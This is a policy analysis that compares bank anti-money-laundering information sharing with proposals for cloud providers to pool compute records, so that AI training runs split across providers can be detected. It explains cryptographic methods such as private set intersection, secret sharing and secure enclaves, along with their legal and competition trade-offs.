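The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published the first-year results in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). Sharing through COSMIC led banks to file another 461 suspicious transaction reports, with a total value above 1.6 billion Singapore dollars (about $1.2 billion). Banks closed 1,152 accounts and put 91 more customers under closer watch. COSMIC led directly to the discovery of two suspicious networks, and further checks by MAS and the banks found several more.

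COSMIC added less than 1% to the roughly 56,000 reports that Singapore's intelligence unit received each year between 2020 and 2024. But the extra reports came from only six banks and involved an average of 3.5 million Singapore dollars each. Their accuracy is harder to judge, because neither a bank's suspicion nor its decision to close an account proves that the customer committed a crime.

FATF wants the sharing to cover more institutions and more kinds of crime. Singapore's government has agreed to add other major banks and allow sharing in "significant cases", according to the Ministry of Finance's *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS plans to finish the expansion within two years.

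COSMIC's red-flag condition limits the commercial harm from sharing because a bank learns mainly about customers that its rivals distrust, which it is unlikely to want to poach. The same condition would make a copy of COSMIC for cloud providers poor at finding split training runs. If a well-known developer with clear ownership pays on time and rents 11,500 H100s from each of four providers, it may not raise a red flag at any of them.

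### Why the Dutch banks gave up monitoring everyone

In 2020, ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to analyse their payments together without waiting for a suspicion to arise. The banks first pseudonymised the data by replacing names and account numbers with codes. TMNL looked for unusual patterns across the five banks and sent alerts back to them. Each bank could then identify its own customers and investigate.

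The Dutch government supported joint monitoring on the grounds that criminals often spread money across different banks to avoid detection, Pinsent Masons reports. TMNL supplemented each bank's own monitoring. The government proposed a bill that would have let banks monitor transactions jointly and outsource the work.

The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 that the bill would make mass surveillance by banks possible. Another objection, in Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*, was that banks were going beyond their role as gatekeepers and taking over detective work that belongs to the state.

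The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation ended TMNL in its original form. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that in July 2024 the banks decided TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began to wind it down. TMNL had covered customers of every risk level (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*), and the Dutch finance minister had expressed strong reservations about the new limits. TMNL said it would change its focus, staffing and structure and write a new business plan (The Paypers, *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR*).

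Article 75 of the regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to form partnerships and share information about customers, their transactions and their risk factors. They must first notify their supervisor and assess the effect on data protection, according to Projective Group (2025). They may share information only about higher-risk customers and those a bank needs to know more about to decide whether they are higher-risk. In principle, they can't pass what they learn to anyone outside the partnership (Projective Group's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Package Alert*). A bank must assess another member's information before turning a customer away because of it.

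This protects ordinary customers, but it makes split transactions harder to find. A launderer who divides the money carefully can look low-risk at every bank, and Article 75 then gives the banks little basis for comparing records. TMNL could have found the pattern because it didn't need anyone to suspect the customer first.

A pool of compute records could avoid this dilemma by including only customers who used more than 10^24 FLOP. It would then include a carefully split run without collecting data on the general public. Nearly all of those customers would be companies, so the privacy objection would be much weaker than it was when five Dutch banks pooled their payments data. But the commercial objection would be stronger, because the pool would consist of the customers that rival clouds most want.

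### Project Aurora's test of pooled analysis

COSMIC's figures count what banks found after sharing, but not what they still missed. Measuring that requires knowing where all the laundering is. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, got round this problem in Project Aurora (2023) by generating synthetic payments and planting laundering networks among them.

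Pooling records should help banks detect money that moves in a circle. Suppose a company at one bank sends $50,000 to a company at a second bank, which sends it to a company at a third, which returns it to the first company. Each bank sees one ordinary payment in and one out, so the circle appears only when somebody combines the three banks' records.

Aurora compared what banks could detect alone with what they could detect by pooling their analysis within a country and across borders. Some arrangements used cryptography so that banks did not have to share their raw data with each other. Pooled analysis found up to three times as many laundering networks as banks working alone and cut false alarms by up to 80%.

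The "up to" figures are best cases, and the two gains may not have come from the same test. The researchers also designed the laundering patterns themselves, whereas real launderers change their methods when banks detect them. Aurora is good evidence that banks miss a lot when their records are kept separate, but it doesn't show that real banks would see a threefold gain, let alone cloud providers.

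Nobody has run a similar test with compute records, though it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could generate a year of contracts for ten imaginary cloud providers, hide some split training runs in the data, and count how many they find by pooling the records. The results would supply the missing error rates for Seferis and Fist's algorithm.

### Where compute differs from payments

| | Banks | Compute providers |
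|---|---|---|
| Customers to compare | Millions | A few thousand large ones |
| Standard identifiers | Strong for people, weaker for companies | None shared between providers |
| Both sides of a transfer | Usually named in the payment record | Each provider sees its own side and an outside address |
| Authority that receives reports | A financial intelligence unit in most countries | None dedicated to compute |
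| Legal immunity for sharing | Yes, for specified purposes | None written for compute records |
| Cost of a false accusation | The customer may lose its bank accounts | The developer may lose months of training and the provider a very large contract |

The main advantage compute providers have over banks is that they would have far fewer customers to check. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers, banks with five million customers between them get 50,000 false alarms. With a trigger of 10^24 FLOP, a compute pool would cover at most about 2,600 customers per million H100s. The same error rate would then produce at most about 26 false alarms per million H100s, few enough for staff to telephone every flagged customer.

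Cloud providers also have more time than banks to compare records. Stolen money can pass through several accounts in an afternoon, so American banks want to share information in real time. Providers could compare records once a month and still have a chance to detect a 90-day training run before it ended.

Banks can identify customers more easily than cloud providers can, but the advantage is smaller than one might expect. Singapore's national identity numbers make it easy to match a person across banks, but the customers in a compute pool would be companies. FATF found that Singapore's information on who ultimately owns companies was largely unverified beyond the banks' own checks, so its accuracy was questionable. Some smaller institutions said that tracing owners could cost too much. When Singapore's banks can't confirm an owner, they refuse to open the account.

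A cloud provider could apply the same rule to anyone who wants thousands of chips. It could also ask for a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that companies already use in financial markets. The register behind the code can list a company's parent, so two providers could link a subsidiary to its owner without building their own system.

Payment records are much better than network records at connecting the two sides of a transfer. A bank transfer must include details of the sender and the recipient, and FATF reports that Singapore's institutions reject transfers if the sender can't supply missing details. A cloud's traffic record contains an internet address, which identifies a network but not necessarily a customer. Cryptocurrency firms are trying to close a similar gap with the "travel rule", which requires them to send customer details with each transfer, but FATF says their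 systems often can't exchange the data. Cloud providers would probably have the same problem if a law required them to label traffic between training sites.

The missing authority would be easier to create. Egan and Heim point out that nobody has the established job of policing access to cloud compute, while 166 financial intelligence units share information on money laundering through the Egmont Group. Such a unit can be small. Singapore's has 50 staff, including 23 analysts, or about 2,450 reports a year per analyst. The unit manages this because software sorts the reports first, and it passed on only 11% of them for further action. If 2,600 compute customers each generated a report every quarter, four or five analysts working at Singapore's pace could handle the roughly 10,400 reports a year. Compute reports might well take longer, at least at first.

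The authority would also have to decide how sure a provider must be before it reports. Dutch banks report transactions that are "unusual", and the country's intelligence unit decides which are suspicious. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, the Netherlands deliberately set this low threshold to spare banks from having to investigate. A low threshold would suit cloud providers even better, because a provider that hosts a quarter of a run can tell that the job is large but not whether anything is wrong.

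The system is expensive even with good rules. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. A compute scheme would cost far less if it stayed limited to a few thousand customers, which is a reason not to let the reporting threshold fall over time.

Banks and clouds also have incentives to err in opposite directions when accusing customers. A bank earns little from most customers and risks a large fine if it keeps a launderer, so it tends to report too much and close accounts too readily. FATF suspects that some low-risk firms in Singapore file reports defensively. Other banks may refuse a customer who has lost one account, which regulators have tried to prevent. According to a comment in The Edge Singapore, a bank should not drop a customer solely because of information from COSMIC, even if the customer is on its watchlist.

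A cloud provider that accuses OpenAI or Anthropic could lose tens of billions of dollars, so it is more likely to say nothing. Immunity from lawsuits would not change that. Regulators would probably have to penalise providers that fail to report, as they did with the Bank of Boston.

An innocent developer can defend itself more easily than an innocent bank customer. Banks are generally forbidden to tell customers about reports on them, because a launderer who was warned would move the money. A cloud provider can ask what the chips are for, and an honest developer can produce its training logs. The question would alert a dishonest developer, but that developer would still have to find another 11,500 H100s before it could continue training elsewhere.

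## Comparing compute records without revealing them

Banks that share records usually see details of each other's customers. Cloud providers might avoid this by using cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own figures to each other.

To find split training runs, a pool of providers has to learn which customers exceed a threshold across all of them together. If x_i is the compute that provider i supplied to a customer in a set period, and C is the threshold, the pool needs to know only whether

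x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n > C

Ideally, nobody would learn a customer's total compute, how much of it each provider supplied or which providers the customer uses, and customers below the threshold would stay hidden altogether. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) compares this kind of problem to an age check in a bar. The barman only needs to know that someone is old enough to drink, but a driving licence also shows their name, address and date of birth.

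### Why coded names give little protection

Seferis and Fist propose using customer identifiers instead of legal names. These identifiers could be hashes, which nobody can convert back into the names. Two providers with the same customer would get the same hash and notice the match.

A rival can identify customers without reversing the hash, by hashing the names of all the likely customers and looking for matching codes. A pool would cover only a few thousand customers, and a laptop can hash that many names in well under a second. Hashing a register of three million companies would take a few seconds. The providers could add a secret key to the hash to keep outsiders from doing this, but every provider would need the key to produce matching codes, so any of them could still test names.

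A central office could instead give each customer a random code. Each provider would need its own customers' codes to label their records, so it could recognise those customers in a rival's list and see how much compute they rent there. These are the customers it competes for most directly.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection is a way for parties to find the entries their lists share without showing the rest. *Efficient and Private Approximations of Distributed Databases Calculations* (2016) outlines a simple version that uses commutative encryption, in which the order of the keys makes no difference. With two providers, A and B, it can work like this:

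1. Both providers use the same public rule to turn each customer's identifier into a number.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, a, divides by a large prime number and keeps the remainder. It sends the results to B.
3. B does the same to A's results with its own secret power, b.
4. B also encrypts its own list with b and sends it to A, which adds a.
5. The providers compare the two lists, which both keys now protect. Equal numbers mean a shared customer.

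The method works because (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a. Suppose the prime is 23, A's secret power a is 3, B's secret power b is 5, and a customer's number is 3. A calculates 3^3 = 27 and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 4. B then calculates 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves 12. In the other order, B calculates 3^5 = 243, which leaves 13, and A then calculates 13^3 = 2,197, which also leaves 12. A customer whose number is 2 ends up as 16, so the two customers don't match. Real systems can use primes hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. B can't test a guessed name against A's encrypted list without A's power.

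The 2016 paper's main objection to such methods is that they reveal the exact number of shared entries. A more basic problem for compute records is that the providers would learn which customers they share, which is commercially sensitive, but not how much those customers rent. Many large AI developers use several clouds, so most matches would be innocent.

A more advanced method, described in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025), has the same limitation. It finds entries that at least t parties have in common. Each party turns each of its entries into one point on a secret curve determined by that entry. All the curves pass through zero at the same place. A central computer takes t points from different parties and checks whether the curve through them also passes through zero there. If it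 does, the points almost certainly come from the same entry. Fewer than t points reveal nothing about the entry. With t set to three, this method would flag a customer who rented one server from each of three clouds but miss a developer who split a very large run between two.

### Adding hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation can handle the amounts in compute records. It covers any method by which several parties calculate an agreed result from their separate inputs. According to *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025), the inputs must stay hidden and the result must be correct.

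Suppose three providers have supplied one customer with 40, 35 and 45 units of compute, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. The total of 120 is above California's threshold of 100 units, but no single provider's figure is. Three separate organisations each run a server to do the calculation. Each provider splits its figure into three shares, choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to the figure. All sums keep only the remainder after division by 1,000, so 1,040 counts as 40.

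| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A (40 units) | 612 | 251 | 177 | 1,040, or 40 |
| Provider B (35 units) | 308 | 894 | 833 | 2,035, or 35 |
| Provider C (45 units) | 129 | 475 | 441 | 1,045, or 45 |
| Each server's total | 49 | 620 | 451 | 1,120, or 120 |

Server 1 receives 612, 308 and 129, which can't be used to infer anything about the providers' amounts, because any three amounts could have produced them. Even if two servers combine their shares, they can't calculate a provider's amount without the third share.

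If the servers published their totals, anyone could add them up to get 120. Provider A could then subtract its own 40 and learn that its rivals had supplied 80. The servers therefore have to compare the sum with the threshold while the sum is still hidden.

They begin by subtracting 101, the smallest whole number above the threshold. Server 1 can do this alone, changing its 49 to 948 (again keeping the remainder). The three shares now add up to 2,019, which leaves a remainder of 19. With a total of only 80 units, the result would have been −21, which counts as 979. A result from 0 to 499 means the total is above the threshold, and one from 500 to 999 means it is not. This example works for totals up to 600 units. Real systems use much larger numbers, and usually a power of two instead of 1,000, so that one binary digit gives the answer.

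No server can see that digit, because it depends on all three shares. To find it, the servers write their shares in binary and add them column by column, keeping every digit split into shares. They can add digits without communicating, but to carry from one column to the next they have to multiply two hidden digits, x and y. For this they use shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c, all prepared in advance. They reveal x − a and y − b, which look random, and use the identity

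xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

Each server can now calculate its share of xy by itself. At the end, the servers combine only their shares of the one digit that indicates "above".

The servers would repeat this for every customer on an agreed list. A provider would enter zero for any company it doesn't serve. Since the shares of zero look as random as any others, the servers could not tell which clouds a customer uses.

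### Using a sealed area of a chip

A trusted execution environment could do the same calculation with ordinary arithmetic, on data that the machine's operator can't read. ACM Queue, a computing magazine, lists versions from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia. The chip signs a report that identifies the code it is running, a process that *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) calls remote attestation.

Providers could compare their records inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and produces a signed report identifying the code it is running. Each provider would check the report and then encrypt its records so that only this code could read them. The code would add up each customer's compute, output the names of those above the threshold and delete the rest of the data. This would be faster than secret sharing and easier to change, for example if providers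 wanted to match customers on several details at once.

The drawback is that all the records come together, unencrypted, inside one chip, so anyone who found a flaw in the chip could read them all. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the most obvious data centres for the job, but whichever company hosted the chip would have physical control of its rivals' records. An auditor or regulator would be a better host.

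| Method | What the result shows | Whom the providers have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed names | Shared customers, and any others that a rival guesses | Every other provider |
| Private set intersection | Shared customers, but not amounts | The other providers, to follow the steps and enter their real lists |
| Secret sharing | "Above" or "not above" | At least one of the three servers, not to pool its shares with the others |
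| Trusted execution environment | "Above" or "not above" | The chip's maker, the authors of the code and the host |
| Ordinary reports to a regulator | Every customer's record, to the regulator | The regulator |

With any of these methods, the result is only as good as the records that the providers enter.

### Existing uses and their cost

Google has used a related method for several years to measure whether online advertisements lead to sales. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and the advertiser knows who bought something and for how much. The two companies encrypt their lists with two keys, as described above, and shuffle them so that neither can see who matched. They also encrypt the purchase amounts in a form that can still be added up. Google has published a version of the software, *Private Join and Compute*, which also computes a joint result without revealing the matches.

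Ion, Kreuter and colleagues report in *On Deploying Secure Computing* that each pair of companies runs the protocol about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 entries on each side. In their tests, a run of that size took 74 seconds and cost 0.084 US cents in computing and network charges, so a day's runs would cost about 84 cents per pair.

A compute pool would have far fewer entries than Google's runs. Comparing hidden totals takes more computation than adding them, but even at a thousand times the cost of one of Google's runs, a monthly run would cost only 84 cents. Cloud providers would spend much more than that on lawyers, auditors and staff to check customers' identities.

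Cloud providers could not reuse Google's method unchanged, because it adds up the spending of all the matched customers. Two providers would learn that their shared customers had used 500 units in total, but not whether any one of them had used more than 100. Google and its advertisers also aren't rivals in this exchange, and both want the answer. Ion and colleagues say that a clear business benefit is a prerequisite for using such complicated methods. A cloud provider gets no such benefit from exposing a large customer, so most providers would probably take part only if a law required it.

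A test with more participants involved Canadian universities and research institutions, which look for internet addresses that contact several of them within a short time, often a sign of an attack. Arpaci and colleagues ran their method on real network logs from 33 institutions, with up to 144,045 addresses each, and found the shared addresses in 170 seconds. They estimate that the best earlier method would have taken days. This was only a test, and in the live programme they describe, which has 106 members, institutions still send their logs unencrypted to CANARIE, which runs their network.

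A design for public agencies comes closer to what a compute regulator would need. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a government body that links citizens' tax and health data. In its method, a neutral collector receives the matching records under coded names, and the agencies that supply the data don't even learn how many records matched. But the collector sees the contents of those records. A record also matches only if every agency holds one for the same person, so in a pool of ten clouds, the method would miss a customer who used three of them unless the other seven entered zeros for that customer.

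Nobody appears to have tried any of these methods on compute records, real or simulated.

### One developer under several names

Cryptographic matching normally requires identical entries. Suppose the customer in the example is called Northfield AI at provider A, Northfield Ireland at B and NF Research at C. The servers would treat these as three customers with 40, 35 and 45 units, and flag none of them. A person reading all three names might suspect that they belong to the same customer, but nobody would see them together.

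Google's method assumes that both sides already use the same identifiers, and Ion and colleagues treat finding those identifiers as a separate problem. Approximate matching methods exist, but Verslype and colleagues note that they need much more computation and communication because they compare more pairs. That would matter less for a compute pool, since two providers with 2,600 customers each have only about 6.8 million pairs to compare. Approximate matching could connect Northfield AI with Northfield Ireland, but probably not with NF Research.

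Providers therefore have to trace ownership before they encrypt their records, and enter the same code for a parent company and all its subsidiaries. They could also compare other details they collect, which according to Heim and colleagues include tax identifiers, bank account numbers, government-issued identity documents and login locations. Two shell companies that pay from the same account would then match even under different names. A careful developer could still avoid a match by using different accounts and documents at each provider.

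Matching too broadly can combine companies that should be counted separately. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, so if the pool combined all companies that share an owner with at least a 25% stake, it would add OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's own. A rule based on who controls a company would avoid this, but providers would need to apply it the same way, and the encryption would make any differences hard to notice.

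### False records

Most practical methods assume that participants follow the agreed steps but may try to learn more from the messages they receive. Ion and colleagues made this assumption in their work for Google because protection against cheating costs much more. They suggest that companies can rely partly on contracts and code audits instead.

Stronger cryptography would force providers to follow the steps, but it could not make them enter true numbers. If provider A wanted to protect a valuable customer, it could enter 15 units instead of 40. The total would be 95, and the servers would correctly report that it is not above 100.

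Digital signatures would prove who sent a figure and that nobody changed it in transit. To check that the figure was correct, an auditor would have to compare a sample of the entries with invoices and the customer's own accounts. Each provider could store a signed, encrypted copy of what it entered, so that it couldn't later claim to have entered something else. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests comparing several independent estimates of a run's compute, such as one based on hardware and one based on energy use, because it is harder to falsify all of them consistently.

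The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose could expose a provider that reported only inference while its chips were training. In small-scale experiments, operators who used the most effective disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model to the same standard. But the meter can't measure FLOP, so it would not show that a provider that reported 15 should have reported 40.

### What the answers give away

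A dishonest provider could also use false entries to learn about its rivals. Suppose provider A sees the results and can repeat the calculation. If it enters 20 units for the customer, the total is 100 and the answer is "not above". If it enters 21, the answer is "above", so A knows that its rivals supplied exactly 80. A can find any rival total up to 100 in seven attempts by halving the range each time. Arpaci and colleagues warn that private set intersection is still vulnerable to this kind of probing even when the method protects against other cheating.

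Repeating the comparison also leaks information, even when every provider is honest. If the providers ran it every day, the total would be only slightly above 100 on the day the answer changed. A provider could then subtract its own share to learn almost exactly how much the others had supplied. Monthly runs would give a much rougher estimate.

With only two providers in the pool, each can use the answer to infer something about the other's records. If a provider has supplied 40 units and learns that the total is above the 100-unit threshold, it knows its competitor has supplied more than 60. With ten providers, it would learn only that the other nine had supplied more than 60 combined.

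The usual protections don't suit this task well. Ion and colleagues suggest removing unusually large values, giving a result only when enough people match, or adding random noise. These work for advertising because the result describes many people at once. A compute pool is meant to identify individual customers with unusually large values, and the first two protections would remove those customers. Noise of up to five units would hide the exact point at which a customer crossed the threshold, but it could also flag a customer with 98 units and miss one with 103.

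Keeping the results from providers altogether is safer. The servers can send their shares of each result directly to a regulator, who combines them. The regulator should also set the dates of the comparisons in advance and allow each provider only one entry per comparison.

### Declared runs and investigations

If the pool counted all compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would always be above 100 units, and a hidden run would not change the answer. Providers should therefore enter only compute that no declaration covers, and leave out work they can confidently classify as inference. Classification mistakes could change the answer. In the example, a provider that wrongly labelled 25 units of training as inference would lower the total from 120 to 95.

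The regulator could instead count everything and compare the flagged names with its own list of declared runs. That would be simpler, but the regulator could not tell whether a company that had declared one large run was also hiding another.

An answer of "above" also doesn't show how far above the threshold the customer is. According to the Joint Research Centre, an estimate based on hardware can differ from one based on the model's design by up to a factor of two. If estimates from invoices are similarly rough, the true total for a customer reported at 120 units might be 80. The servers could sort customers into bands, such as 100 to 150 units and above 150, but every extra band reveals more about the customers in it.

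A person therefore has to investigate each flagged customer. The investigator must know the customer's real name, so a system that uses coded names needs a lawful way to reverse them. Verslype and colleagues list this reversal as a desirable feature, under strong legal conditions and for purposes such as law enforcement. A regulator who has the name could order each provider to hand over its records for that customer alone, while a private pool could only request them.

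Somebody also has to oversee the investigator, but an overseer that sees everything is itself a new risk. Bluemke and colleagues call this the "recursive oversight problem". They point out that an auditor can use cryptography to check that the agreed calculation ran correctly without seeing the data. For example, the auditor could confirm that the regulator had not secretly lowered the threshold to 10 units to obtain more names.

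### Competition concerns that encryption removes

Cloud providers that contribute encrypted records and get nothing back would avoid the main objection to Agri Stats, because they could not use the pool to track each other's business. They could also submit current records, since the usual reason for delaying data is to keep recent figures from rivals.

Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, asks the US antitrust agencies to say that an information exchange raises less concern if it uses aggregation, anonymisation, independent administrators or access controls. Abbott is a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, but this is one person's proposal and the agencies have not adopted it. The proposal would not cover exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. That would clearly exclude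 prices, and might exclude each provider's compute total once providers could use a method that reveals only whether a threshold was exceeded.

Abbott also wants a safe harbour for companies that compare and test privacy technologies. Cloud providers could rely on it to test an encrypted exchange with invented records.

Even if the providers encrypted their records for the comparison, they would still have to meet to agree on the list of customers, the threshold and the rules for tracing owners, so the risks of collusion and group boycott would remain. In the EU, a result from which one provider could learn that a customer also uses another might still count as strategic information.

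It is also uncertain whether customer contracts allow these comparisons. A provider could argue that it disclosed nothing, because random shares are meaningless on their own. The customer could reply that it never agreed to let the provider use its confidential records to reveal something about it.

Sending the results only to a regulator would deal with most of these concerns, but it also weakens the case for encryption. If a law already requires providers to report to that regulator, ordinary reports are simpler, and they let the regulator correct mistakes, see how far a customer is above the threshold and notice that Northfield AI and NF Research have the same address. However, the regulator would then hold a database of every large customer's computing, which someone could leak or misuse.

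Secret sharing is more useful when providers don't all answer to one authority. The Joint Research Centre says about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the European Commission would need help from other governments to check many of the runs its law covers. American providers might be reluctant to give their customer records to the Commission, as might European providers to give theirs to the US government. The Commission, a US agency and an independent auditor could each run one of the three servers. Even if two of them compared everything they had received, they couldn't read a provider's records.
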